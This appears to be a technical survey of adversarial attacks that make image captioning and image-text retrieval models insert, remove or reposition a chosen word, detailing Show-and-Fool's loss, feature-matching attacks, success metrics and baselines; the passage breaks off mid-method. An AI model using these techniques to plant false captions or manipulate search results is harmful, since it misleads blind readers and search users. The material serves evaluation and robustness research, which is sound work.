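# Adversarial attacks that change a single word in image captioning and image-text retrieval

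## How these models choose words, and what counts as changing one

Image captioning models write a sentence that describes a picture. Image-text retrieval models find the pictures that match a text, or the texts that match a picture. Neural networks do both tasks and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately makes a small change to the input, usually too small for a person to notice, that changes the output in a way that suits the attacker. Researchers first studied these attacks on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Because a caption is a sentence, an attacker can target part of it. A single-word attack adds "dog" to the caption of a picture without a dog, or removes "knife" from the caption of a picture that shows one. In retrieval, replacing one word in a query or altering one picture can change which items are returned.

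Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) presented Show-and-Fool, one of the first attacks on a captioning model, in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. They list image search and web access for blind people among the uses of captioning. One wrong noun can do harm in both, because a blind reader can't check the caption against the picture, and a search engine that indexes pictures by their captions will file the picture under the wrong word.

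### From picture to sentence

A captioning model has an encoder, which turns the pixels into features (numbers that summarise what the picture contains), and a decoder, which turns the features into a sentence one token at a time. A token was a whole word in early captioning models but is often part of a word in current ones, so a rare noun may take several steps to write. Early models such as Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell used a convolutional neural network (a type built for images) as the encoder. Their decoder was a recurrent neural network, which keeps track of the sentence so far. Vision-language models are language models that also take images as input. When prompted to describe an image, they too write one token at a time.

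At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the caption so far is "a", and the logits for the next token are 5.0 for "dog" and 4.6 for "cat". "Dog" is about one and a half times as probable as "cat". An attacker who shifts the gap by slightly more than 0.4 in favor of "cat" makes it the more probable word, and can do so without making the picture look more like a cat to a person.

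*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) defines captioning as modelling the probability of a token sequence t₁, …, tₙ given an image I. The chain rule of probability splits this into one factor per step:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | I) = p(t₁ | I) × p(t₂ | I, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | I, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability of each word after the first depends on the words already written, so it is hard to change one word and nothing else. Suppose a model captions a picture "a dog lying on a sofa". If an attack changes "dog" to "boat", the decoder has to continue from "a boat", and "lying" is now an unlikely third word. The caption may well become "a boat floating on a lake", although the attacker only wanted to replace "dog". Altering the pixels also alters the image features the decoder works from, so even words before the target can change. A collateral change is any change to the caption that the attacker did not intend.

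Show-and-Tell feeds the image features to the decoder only at the first step, whereas Show-Attend-and-Tell feeds them in at every step, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*. In Show-and-Tell, the picture can therefore influence the sixth word only through the decoder's running record of the first five. According to *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021), the dependence between words makes the gradients (the slopes an attacker uses to decide which way to push each pixel) much harder to compute for a captioning model than for an image classifier.

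### Decoding

The probabilities do not settle which sentence comes out. That also depends on the decoding rule.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revises it. Beam search, as *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) describes it, keeps a list of the N most probable partial sentences, computes the probabilities of the next word for each, and cuts the extended list back to the best N. With N = 1, this is greedy decoding.

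Greedy decoding and beam search can produce different captions from the same probabilities. Suppose that after "a" the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "man" 0.4, and that the most probable completion has probability 0.3 after "dog" and 0.6 after "man". Greedy decoding picks "dog" and ends with a sentence of probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Beam search with a width of two keeps both words and returns the "man" sentence, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If an attack had made "dog" more probable than "man", it would have succeeded under greedy decoding and failed under beam search, on the same model and image.

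Published systems have used quite different beam sizes. *Show and Tell* (2016) used a beam of 20 and found that greedy decoding lowered BLEU, a score of overlap with reference captions, by 2 points on average. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* found that a beam of 2 typically worked best on MSCOCO, the standard captioning dataset, and used 5 for demonstrations. A third rule, sampling, draws each word at random according to its probability, so the same picture can get a different caption on each run. A claim that an attack changed a word therefore applies to a particular model with a particular decoding rule, and under sampling a single run is weak evidence for it.

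### Retrieval by similarity

A retrieval model finds existing images or texts instead of writing new text. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a vector in a shared space. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together. To answer a query, the system computes the similarity between the query's embedding and that of every item in the collection, usually as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and ranks the items by similarity.

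CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, ranks items by similarity alone. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a second stage in ALBEF and TCL. These models use similarity to pick a shortlist of candidates, then a further network processes the picture and text together and computes a matching score that decides the final order. An attacker can hide an item from such a system by keeping it off the shortlist or lowering its matching score, but has to get an item past both stages to make it appear.

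The usual measure of retrieval quality is R@k ("recall at k"), the share of queries for which a correct item is among the first k results. If the right image comes first for 700 of 1,000 text queries, R@1 is 70%. The test set of Flickr30K, a common benchmark, has 1,000 images with five captions each. An attack on text-to-image search only has to push the one correct image out of the first k results, but an attack on image-to-text search has to push out all five correct captions, since any of them counts as a correct result.

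Attack papers use the label "R@1" for nearly the opposite of what it usually measures. *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results under "R@1" but defines the number as the share of cases in which no correct item is among the first k, so a higher number is better for the attacker. The result also depends heavily on k. For one attack on ALBEF that altered both pictures and captions, Lu and colleagues report success rates in image-to-text search of 65.69% at k = 1, 47.60% at k = 5 and 42.10% at k = 10. In more than a third of the successes at k = 1, a correct caption was still within the first ten results.

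### The size of the change

A perturbation, written δ, is the array of changes that an attacker adds to the pixel values, so that the model receives I + δ instead of the original image I. Distortion is the measured size of the perturbation, and two common measures are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm measures the overall size of the changes, as the square root of the sum of their squares. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value.

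Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both cap the L-infinity norm at 2/255, so each colour value can change by at most two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The same cap allows a larger L2 norm in images with more pixels, so an L2 figure means little without the resolution. If every value moves by the full 2/255, the L2 norm is 3.04 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 5.22 for one of 384 by 384, the two input sizes in the experiments of Lu and colleagues.

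The norm of an image perturbation is hard to interpret without the pixel scale. Some code stores pixel values between 0 and 1, and some between −1 and 1. Converting from the first scale to the second means multiplying by two and subtracting one. A perturbation is the difference between two images, so the subtraction cancels, and the same physical change has twice the L2 and L-infinity norms on the [−1, 1] scale.

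Distortion figures measured on different pixel scales can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues use the [−1, 1] scale and report an average L2 distortion of 2.213 for attacks that force a complete caption on Show-and-Tell. Xu and colleagues use [0, 1] and report 2.35 for one of their own methods on the same task and model. Converted to [0, 1], the first figure is about 1.11, less than half the second. Xu and colleagues also ran Show-and-Fool, the attack by Chen and colleagues, and got 1.52 and 1.74 on the [0, 1] scale for two versions of its objective. These are still higher than 1.11, probably because the set-ups differed. Chen and colleagues searched for a good balance between success and distortion on each image and averaged over successful attacks only, while Xu and colleagues fixed the balance in advance and averaged over all attempts.

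Both norms approximate how visible a change is, but they do this poorly for some kinds of change. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) recolour objects or blend in a texture from another picture, with no limit on either norm. The changes to pixel values are large, but smooth or patterned enough to look natural. To test this, the researchers showed people an attacked picture from an image-classification experiment beside its original and asked which was realistic. People picked the recoloured picture 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean that they could not tell. A human study is the relevant measure for attacks of this type, because an L2 threshold would wrongly class them as crude.

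### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, such as how much the logit of "cat" would rise if a given pixel became slightly brighter. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs. Liu and colleagues divide black-box attacks into query-based and transfer-based attacks. In a query-based attack, the attacker repeatedly tries an input and adjusts it based on the output, which can take a great many queries. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model they do have, and then uses it against the victim model without any trial runs. A perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a model it was not computed on.

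In many real cases, an attacker has partial access to the model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the vision encoder, because an attacker can prepare images against a known open-source model and use them on any system with the same encoder. In one of its examples, a vision-language model describes a military tank as an ambulance. The decoder is often harder to access. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* criticizes earlier methods for relying on the language model's objective function, which an attacker frequently does not have. A success rate obtained with full access is an upper estimate for an attacker with less, so it helps to check the access before reading the rate.

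### Six goals and their criteria

"Changing one word" covers several different aims. The table gives each with the test that an attempt has to pass.

| Goal | The attempt succeeds if | The test ignores |
|---|---|---|
| A word present anywhere (keyword attack) | the chosen word occurs somewhere in the caption | its place, and every other word |
| A word at a fixed position (fixed-position attack) | the chosen word stands exactly at the chosen place | the words at all other places |
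| A word removed | a word of the original caption no longer occurs | what replaces it, even a synonym |
| A word replaced, the rest kept | the new word stands where the old one stood and all other words are unchanged | nothing in the wording |
| One word of a retrieval query changed | no correct item is among the first k results for the altered query | which items come up instead |
| An item made to rank for a query word | the attacker's item is among the first k results for queries with that word | the item's rank for other queries |

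Chen and colleagues use the keyword test for single words, and any caption that contains the word passes. Xu and colleagues use the fixed-position test, in which an attempt scores zero unless the words at the chosen positions match exactly. For attacks on several positions at once, they also measure precision and recall, which give partial credit. Precision is the share of the words produced at those positions that are correct, and recall is the share of the target words that appear in their assigned positions. The two differ only when the caption ends before it reaches all the chosen positions.

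*CaptionFool* (2026) credits Ji and colleagues (2022) with a targeted attack that deletes specific words from captions. The removal test is weak because a caption that swaps "dog" for "puppy" passes, even though it wouldn't mislead any reader. A tester should also list synonyms that must be absent.

The strictest caption goal is to replace one word and keep the rest. Bhattad and colleagues demonstrate this by changing the second word of a caption to "dog", and they consider it harder than attacking a classifier. This is because, under the chain rule, each word's probability depends on the words before it. The attacker has to change one of the decoder's choices and preserve every later one, even though the new word shifts their probabilities.

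Liu and colleagues formally define a successful retrieval attack as one that keeps the correct text out of the first k results. The change to the picture must stay under an L-infinity cap, and the change to the text must stay under a limit, which is one word in their experiments. In their notation, the items in the searched collection are altered too. This attacker therefore controls both the query and the database, a much stronger position than being able only to rephrase a query.

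All six goals are specific. An attacker may also want only to spoil the caption in any way, but success at this untargeted aim is a poor measure of an attack. When Xu and colleagues tried it on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the model produced ungrammatical strings. Almost every sequence of words is a bad caption, so they saw no point in counting how many captions such an attack had spoiled.

### One result, several verdicts

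An invented example shows how much an attack's measured success depends on the choice of test. A model captions a picture "a red bus parked on the street". The attacker wants to change "bus" to "taxi" and keep everything else, so the desired caption is "a red taxi parked on the street". Attack A produces "a taxi driving down a city street". Attack B produces "a red car parked on the street". The last column scores the original caption, without any attack.

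| Test | Attack A | Attack B | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "taxi" anywhere in the caption | pass | fail | fail |
| "taxi" as the third word | fail | fail | fail |
| "taxi", a synonym or a hypernym | pass | pass | fail |
| BLEU-1 against the desired caption | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| BLEU-2 against the desired caption | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Other original words still in place | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

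A hypernym is a more general word for the same thing, as "car" is for "taxi". In a side experiment with attacks designed for image classifiers, Chen and colleagues accepted hypernyms up to five levels above the target. Their example chain goes from "broccoli" through "vegetable" and "produce" to "food", so a caption that mentions food would count as a hit for broccoli. They note that this is a much weaker test than requiring an exact caption.

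BLEU-1 is the share of the caption's words that also occur in a reference caption. BLEU-2 combines this with the share of matching two-word runs, and a penalty applies to captions shorter than the reference. Six of the seven words in Attack B's caption are in the desired one, so its BLEU-1 score is 0.86. The original caption gets the same score without any attack, because it too differs from the desired caption in one word. When the goal is a single word, BLEU cannot distinguish a near miss from no effect, and here it gives the lowest score to the only attack that produced "taxi". It is better suited to attacks on whole captions. For one-word goals, a report should give both the exact-word rate and the share of other words preserved, since either alone can make an attack look better than it is.

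### The rate without an attack

A target word can appear in a caption even without an attack. Suppose a tester picks "man" as the target, attacks 1,000 pictures, and finds "man" in 400 of the resulting captions. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the stated criterion, is 40%. But if 150 of the original captions already contained "man", a perturbation that had no effect would have scored 15%.

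There are two ways to correct for this. Subtraction gives the net rise in the word's frequency, which is 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. Exclusion drops the 150 pictures whose captions already contained the word and measures how many of the other 850 gained it. If 120 of the 150 kept "man" under attack, then 280 of the 850 gained it, which is 33%. Subtraction gives a lower figure because it deducts the 30 captions that lost the word from the gains and divides by all 1,000 pictures instead of 850. Exclusion is better for measuring how often an attacker can plant a word where it was absent.

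Published protocols only partly exclude words that would be likely to appear without an attack. Chen and colleagues take their keywords from the caption of another, randomly chosen picture and accept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which excludes "a" and "the". The rule still allows words like "man" and "sitting", which are common enough in MSCOCO captions to appear in the captions of both pictures. Xu and colleagues never test the first word, since most captions begin with "a" and an attacker could succeed there without changing the caption.

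Attacks that remove a word need the reverse correction. Only pictures whose original caption contains the word can count as attempts, and the tester also needs to know how often the word disappears under random noise of the same size, or from one sampled caption to the next. In retrieval, Liu and colleagues' measure, as worded, also counts queries that had already failed before the attack, so any such figure should be reported with the failure rate on unaltered input. Similarly, a planted item may already rank for the query word before it is altered.

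Comparisons between two models also need a baseline for how much their captions differ on unaltered pictures. Chen and colleagues had Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell caption the same 1,000 unaltered pictures and scored one model's captions against the other's. BLEU-1 was 0.649 and BLEU-4, which counts runs of up to four words, was 0.352. Two models that differ this much on ordinary pictures will not produce identical captions for an attacked one either, so a low score on the second model may reflect different phrasing as much as resistance to the attack.

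## Making a chosen word appear anywhere in the caption

In a keyword attack, the chosen word can appear anywhere in the caption, with any other words around it. The method in Chen and colleagues' Show-and-Fool needs white-box access because the attacker computes gradients from the decoder's logits back to the pixels. The keyword results are for Show-and-Tell, a 2015 recurrent model whose tokens are whole words.

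### The objective

The attacker wants to change the caption and also keep the perturbation small. Show-and-Fool combines the two aims in one quantity and searches for the perturbation δ that makes it smallest:

c × loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖₂², with every pixel value of I + δ between −1 and 1

The loss falls as the caption gets closer to what the attacker wants. The second term is the squared L2 distortion. The constant c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a given fall in the loss.

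An optimiser that adjusts δ directly can push a pixel value outside the valid range. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues compute y = arctanh(I) for each pixel value I and let the optimiser adjust a new variable w, so that the attacked value is tanh(y + w). The tanh of any number lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel. For example, a pixel value of 0.5 has y = 0.55. Setting w = 1 raises the value to 0.91, and w = 10 raises it to just under 1. The arctanh is infinite for pure black (−1) and pure white (1), so *Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019), which uses the same substitution, first multiplies the image by 0.9999.

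The right c varies by image. If it is too small, the optimiser keeps distortion low but leaves the caption unchanged. If it is too large, the attack works but adds more noise than necessary. Chen and colleagues start at c = 1 and multiply by ten until the attack succeeds. They then try values halfway between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked (their text swaps "largest" and "smallest", which would not narrow the search). If 1 fails and 10 works, the next value is 5.5, and if that works too, the next is 3.25.

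The search runs for up to five rounds of 1,000 steps each with the Adam optimiser. For whole-caption attacks, a round took about 38 seconds per picture on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, so all five take about three minutes. Chaturvedi and Garain later timed the published code at 178 seconds per picture on the same type of card.

### A loss that accepts any position

For a keyword K and a position t in the caption, the gap is the highest logit of any other word at that position minus the logit of K. A negative gap means that K is the top word there. Chen and colleagues define the loss as

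loss = sum over keywords K of [ minimum over positions t of max(−ε, gap of K at t) ]

The inner part is a hinge function that falls as the keyword's score rises relative to those of other words, then stays at −ε once the keyword leads by the margin ε. The keyword experiments use ε = 1, so the keyword must be about 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely word before the term goes flat. After that, only the distortion term affects the search.

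Taking the minimum over positions lets the word appear anywhere, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a position for it. Suppose the caption is "a cake sitting on a table" and the keyword is "dog". At position 2, "cake" scores 9.0 and "dog" 5.0, a gap of 4.0. At position 6, "table" scores 8.0 and "dog" 1.5, a gap of 6.5. If the gaps elsewhere are larger still, the loss is 4.0, and its gradient raises the score of "dog" and lowers that of "cake" at position 2 only. If another position's gap becomes the smallest as the picture changes, the minimum switches to that position.

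To compute these logits, the decoder needs the preceding words as input. An attacker targeting a whole caption feeds in that caption, but an attacker targeting a keyword doesn't know the final caption in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore start with the caption of the unaltered picture. After every five optimisation steps, they run the model on the altered picture and use its new caption as the input for the next five.

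Without these refreshes, the loss would soon be based on a caption that the model no longer produces. Suppose the attacker also wants "frisbee", and its score at position 6 is computed from the input "a cake sitting on a". Once "dog" overtakes "cake" at position 2, the real caption continues from "a dog", so that score is out of date. Refreshing at every step would keep the input current but add a full captioning run each time. Refreshing every five steps is a compromise, and the loss can still jump when the input caption changes.

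The loss also refers to one chain of top words, whereas beam search compares several. Chen and colleagues' published code has a beam-size setting, which a tester should match to the system under test. It also accepts typed-in keywords, so a tester can try words that matter for a particular use instead of random ones.

### When two keywords compete for one place

Two or more keywords may have their smallest gaps at the same position, where only one keyword can appear. Chen and colleagues call this keyword collision. In an invented example, the attacker wants both "dog" and "cat", with a margin of 1. At position 2, "dog" scores 7.5, "cat" 7.4 and "man" 6.0. At position 5, "table" scores 8.0 and "cat" 3.0. No other position gives either keyword a smaller gap than position 2, so the two collide there.

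| Term | At position 2 | At position 5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 7.4 − 7.5 = −0.1 | above 0 | −0.1 |
| "cat", without the gate | 7.5 − 7.4 = 0.1 | 8.0 − 3.0 = 5.0 | 0.1 |
| "cat", with the gate | a very large number | 8.0 − 3.0 = 5.0 | 5.0 |

Without a correction, the two terms add up to zero, although the model writes only "dog". The optimiser also cannot make progress, because raising "cat" by 0.05 at position 2 lowers the term for "cat" by 0.05 and raises the term for "dog" by 0.05. The sum stays at zero as long as these are the top two words at that position and their scores are within the margin of each other.

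Chen and colleagues fix this with a gate. When one keyword is the top word at a position, the gate replaces every other keyword's term there with a number far larger than any usual logit. The minimum for "cat" then moves to position 5, where it is 5.0. The total rises from 0 to 4.9, which correctly shows that one word is still missing, and following the gradient now raises the logit of "cat" relative to that of "table". If both words were in place with the full margin, the total would be −2.

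### Logits or probabilities

Show-and-Fool also has a version based on probabilities. For each keyword, the loss is the negative logarithm of the keyword's highest probability at any position in the caption. Chen and colleagues recommend logits for testing models in general, because the gradient of the softmax probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Defensive distillation pushes probabilities towards those extremes, which leaves the attacker with almost no gradient.

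This argument is weaker than it looks because the loss uses the logarithm of p, which cancels the factor p. The slope of the loss becomes −(1 − p), which is close to −1 when the keyword is improbable. Problems arise mainly when p is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Both versions worked on the undefended Show-and-Tell model.

### Results on Show-and-Tell

Chen and colleagues attacked a pre-trained Show-and-Tell model with an Inception-v3 encoder, using 1,000 random pictures from the MSCOCO validation set. The keywords were content words from the model's captions of other pictures. A keyword attack succeeded if the caption contained every keyword, and a whole-caption attack succeeded if the caption matched the target exactly. The distortions are averages over successful attempts, with pixel values scaled to [−1, 1].

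| Target | Success, logits | Mean L2, logits | Success, probabilities | Mean L2, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |

The difference between 97.1% and 97.5% is within chance variation for this sample size, so it is not good evidence that two keywords were easier than one. For a single keyword, the probability version did better on both success and distortion, which is a reason to run both versions in a test. Its lower distortion is partly expected because it has no margin to reach.

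Forcing two keywords into the caption took more distortion on average than forcing a whole caption. The keywords come from a caption the model can write, and any perturbation that produces this caption also produces the keywords, so the smallest perturbation for the keywords can't be larger than the smallest one for the caption. The keyword search is probably harder for the optimiser because the minimum moves and the input caption changes, so it often stops short of the best solution. Chen and colleagues expected keywords to allow more freedom but to be difficult to optimise. The measured distortion is therefore an upper estimate of what an attacker needs.

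A distortion of 1.589 is very small. For Inception-v3's 299 by 299 pixel input, the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 0.4 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file. Saving the picture with 8 bits per colour can erase many changes smaller than half a step. A tester should save and reload the attacked picture before scoring the caption, unless the attacker can feed unrounded numbers straight into the model.

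Excluding pictures whose captions already contained the keyword would barely lower the success rate. If one in ten captions had contained it and kept it, the rate on the remaining pictures would still be 96.8%. The effect on average distortion could be larger, because the excluded pictures need hardly any perturbation and so lower the average.

Chen and colleagues also deliberately took the target words from the model's own captions, since a captioning model can only produce the kind of sentence it has learned from its training data. The 97.1% rate therefore applies to ordinary MSCOCO vocabulary. An attacker who needs a word the model seldom uses, such as the name of a weapon, may succeed less often.

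### Failed attempts and the rest of the sentence

Most failed three-keyword attacks still put at least one of the keywords in the caption. At c = 1, 72.4% of the failed captions contained at least one, and the average was 1.07 keywords per caption. At c = 10,000, every failed caption contained at least one, 58.6% contained two, and the average was 1.59. Chen and colleagues give the average for failures as about 1.5, but this holds only for c of 100 or more, where the mean distortion was between 12.95 and 29.37, roughly 5 to 11 times the average for successful three-keyword attacks.

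The percentages in this breakdown fit a total of 29 failed pictures, but 4.0% of 1,000 is 40. The three-keyword rate may therefore have been calculated from about 725 attempts, perhaps because some borrowed captions had fewer than three eligible words.

Successful attacks often changed far more of the caption than the keywords. In one example, an attack with the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" changed "A cake that is sitting on a table" to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". The model's second-choice caption had no cat and its third had no frisbee, so a slightly different decoding rule could have made the attack only partly successful. In another example, an attack with the keywords "soccer", "group" and "playing" changed a caption about a giraffe into one about young men playing soccer.

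These other changes occur because the objective has no term for the original words. The new captions are still fluent and believable, so they suit an attacker who wants a false description. But the loss doesn't help someone who wants to replace only the cake and get "a dog sitting on a table". Xu and colleagues use a different method that can at least set the word's position. Chen and colleagues also report that whole-caption perturbations transfer to Show-Attend-and-Tell if the attacker accepts more distortion.

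### Fooling the classifier is not enough

Show-and-Tell's encoder is an image classifier without its last layer, so an attacker might try to fool only the classifier. Chen and colleagues tested this on 800 ImageNet pictures that Inception-v3 classified correctly. The true label and the random target label each had to share at least one word with the captioning model's vocabulary.

They used two standard attacks. I-FGSM takes repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises distortion plus a hinge loss on the logits, much as Show-and-Fool does. Both made the classifier output the target label every time.

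Far fewer attacks worked when Show-and-Tell captioned the same altered pictures, even though a hypernym of the target label counted as a success. I-FGSM succeeded on 34.5% of pictures, with a mean distortion of 15.596, and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 22.4%, with a mean distortion of 2.870. Fine-tuning may explain part of the drop. Training a captioning model often changes the encoder's weights, which makes a perturbation computed on the original classifier less effective.

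Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) got a similar result with visible patches in *CAPatch*. They optimised one patch to make the classifier ResNet-101 output "bus" and another to make it output "bird", then pasted each onto 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Show-Attend-and-Tell, which used the same ResNet-101 as its encoder, wrote "bus" in 40.4% of captions and "bird" in 32.1%. One caption kept most of the original scene, but the horse that had been eating grass was now "eating a large bird in the grass".

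A simplified example shows why. Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, one for bus-like features and one for dog-like features, and the classifier picks the larger. A picture of a bus gives (8, 1), and a picture of a dog gives (1, 9). To change the bus picture's label to "dog", an attacker only has to move its output to (5, 5.1). The decoder still receives strong evidence of a bus and may write "a bus with a dog in it", or leave the dog out. Real encoders output many more numbers, 2,048 in the case of Inception-v3, so an attacker can change the label in many ways while leaving most of the features unchanged.

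### Matching the features

In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker chooses a target picture and tries to give the source picture the same features, which requires no access to the decoder. If the features matched exactly, the decoder would receive the same input for both pictures and, under greedy decoding or beam search, write the same caption.

A neural network called the generator turns a fixed random pattern into an array of pixel changes, the perturbation. The attacker scales this output, adds it to a source picture and clips the sum to the valid pixel range. A pre-trained classifier with its top layers removed extracts features from the altered picture and the target picture. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of features. Its gradient shows how the altered picture should change, and the attacker trains the generator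 to produce that change.

The paper calls this a GAN, a design in which two networks train against each other, but here the "discriminator" is an existing classifier that only supplies features. The generator always receives the same input pattern, so once trained it produces the same perturbation for every picture. The researchers trained it on all training pictures of a source class, with one randomly chosen target picture.

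Show-and-Tell produced exactly the target picture's caption in 31.9% of cases at the smallest perturbation (mean L2 distortion 1.76) and 64.1% at the largest (6.56). The paper's comparison with Chen and colleagues lists 66.7% for Show-and-Tell, but that figure comes from its experiment on Show-Attend-and-Tell.

A looser criterion uses METEOR, an overlap score that also counts synonyms, and accepts any caption that scores above 0.15 against the target caption. By this criterion, 71.3% to 90.1% of attacks on Show-and-Tell succeed. The threshold is low. Chen and colleagues measured an average METEOR of 0.300 between two models' captions for the same unaltered pictures. One model's captions before and after a strong attack should have little in common, but they still averaged 0.110.

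Among attacks that had failed to produce the target caption, between 93.7% and 96.2% of captions contained at least one keyword, and between 88.4% and 90.7% contained three. These rates measure partial success, not how often an attacker can plant a given word, so they are not directly comparable to the results of Show-and-Fool, although they look as strong.

The keywords were also easier because they had to appear both in the target caption and among the classifier's top three labels, which limits them to objects that the encoder recognises well. The three-keyword rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of failure as a METEOR score below 0.15, because a caption that shares three content words with its target would usually score higher.

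### Do the two findings conflict?

Chen and colleagues concluded that attacking the encoder alone works poorly, but the generator method succeeded by doing just that. The results are compatible because the attacks target different outputs of the same network. Chen and colleagues changed the classification label, which leaves many features as they were, while the generator method matches the features and so changes everything the decoder receives. The poor results are therefore evidence only against attacks on the classification layer.

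The best check comes from Chaturvedi and Garain, who ran a feature-matching attack and Show-and-Fool on the same model from the same starting picture. Their method has no generator and adjusts each picture's pixels directly until its features resemble the target's. It predates the generator paper's claim to be the first attack through the encoder alone. All rates in the table are for Show-and-Tell.

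| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Criterion | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, run by Chen and colleagues | class label | a label word or hypernym in the caption | 22.4% |
| I-FGSM, run by Chen and colleagues | class label | a label word or hypernym in the caption | 34.5% |
| Generator method | encoder features | exact caption | 31.9% to 64.1% |
| Chaturvedi and Garain, from a natural picture | encoder features | exact caption | 56.9% |
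| Show-and-Fool, run by Chaturvedi and Garain | decoder logits | exact caption | 95.1% |

Feature matching did better than the label attacks under a much stricter criterion, except for the generator method at its smallest perturbation. But it did clearly worse than an attack through the decoder. When Chaturvedi and Garain started from a blank image and allowed visible noise, their success rate rose to 74.0%. The remaining failures were often near misses, because small differences in the features can still change a word or two.

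Attacks that use the decoder also need much less noise. The typical pixel change was about 16 steps out of 255 for feature matching and 0.6 for Show-and-Fool. Chaturvedi and Garain explain that an attack through the decoder can stop as soon as the right caption appears, whereas theirs runs for a fixed number of steps without checking the caption. But their attack needs under 8 seconds per picture.

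The distortion reported for the generator method, an L2 norm of 6.56, is harder to explain. On the same [−1, 1] scale, the noise in Chaturvedi and Garain's experiment corresponds to a norm of about 67, ten times as large, for a similar success rate. Yet a perturbation shared by a whole class of pictures would normally have to be larger than one made for a single picture. The low figure needs to be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

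In *Ask, Attend, Attack*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) also argue that attacks without access to the decoder lose part of the target's meaning during optimisation. A failed classifier attack is therefore weak evidence that a captioning model is safe. Feature matching is a better test against an attacker who knows only the encoder, and Show-and-Fool against one who has the whole model.

All these rates come from models with convolutional encoders and recurrent decoders, most of which have a vocabulary of whole words. Transformers have since replaced both parts in most captioning systems. Parekh reports in *CaptionFool* a 94–96% success rate at making transformer captioning models produce chosen captions, after changing 7 of the 577 patches into which the model divides a picture. The keyword loss needs a change for models that split words into several tokens. It accepts a single token at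 any position, but a split word appears only if all its tokens come one after another in the right order.

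## Forcing a word at a chosen position

In a keyword attack, the target word can appear anywhere in the caption. The attack by Xu and colleagues also fixes the word's position, so an attacker can require "holding" as the third word and leave the other words open. Xu and colleagues call a caption with only some words fixed a partial caption. If the attacker fixes every word, the attack becomes a whole-caption attack. The method needs white-box access, and its perturbations rarely work on other captioning models.

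### Adding up the fillings

An open position can hold any word in the vocabulary. The probability of the fixed words is therefore a sum over every way of filling the open positions:

P(fixed words | I + δ) = sum over all fillings of P(fixed words and filling | I + δ)

Suppose a caption begins with "a" and the attacker wants "holding" at position 3. At position 2, the model gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. The probability of "holding" is 0.5 after "a man" and 0.1 after "a dog", so its total probability at position 3 is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. Words after position 3 don't affect this total, because the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1.

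Xu and colleagues look for the perturbation that makes this quantity as large as possible:

ln P(fixed words | I + δ) − λ × ‖δ‖₂², with every pixel value of I + δ between 0 and 1

The constant λ works in the opposite direction to c in Show-and-Fool. A larger λ gives less distortion and fewer successes.

A high sum does not guarantee that the model writes the word. Suppose instead that position 2 has "man" at 0.4, "woman" at 0.3 and "boy" at 0.3, and that "holding" has a probability of 0.1 after "man" but 0.9 after either of the others. The sum is 0.04 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 0.58. Greedy decoding picks "man" and then, if "riding" has the remaining 0.9, writes "a man riding". Beam search doesn't help, at least over these three words, because "a man riding" has a probability of 0.36 and "a woman holding" only 0.27.

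The sum equals the success rate only under sampling. In the first example the sum was 0.38, yet greedy decoding would write "a man holding" unless a single other word had all of the remaining 0.5. In the second example, the sum would have to exceed 0.8 before greedy decoding was certain to write "holding". Xu and colleagues therefore score the caption the model produces, not the sum.

### Estimating the open words

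The sum is far too long to compute term by term. The captioning vocabulary in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* has 10,096 words, so three open positions allow about a trillion fillings. The first optimiser, generalised expectation maximisation, alternates between guessing the open words and changing the picture:

1. Going from left to right, it gives every word at each open position a probability based on the words before it. If an earlier position is also open, it averages the log probabilities over that position's likely words.
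2. It keeps the three most probable words at each open position, which cuts a trillion fillings to 27.
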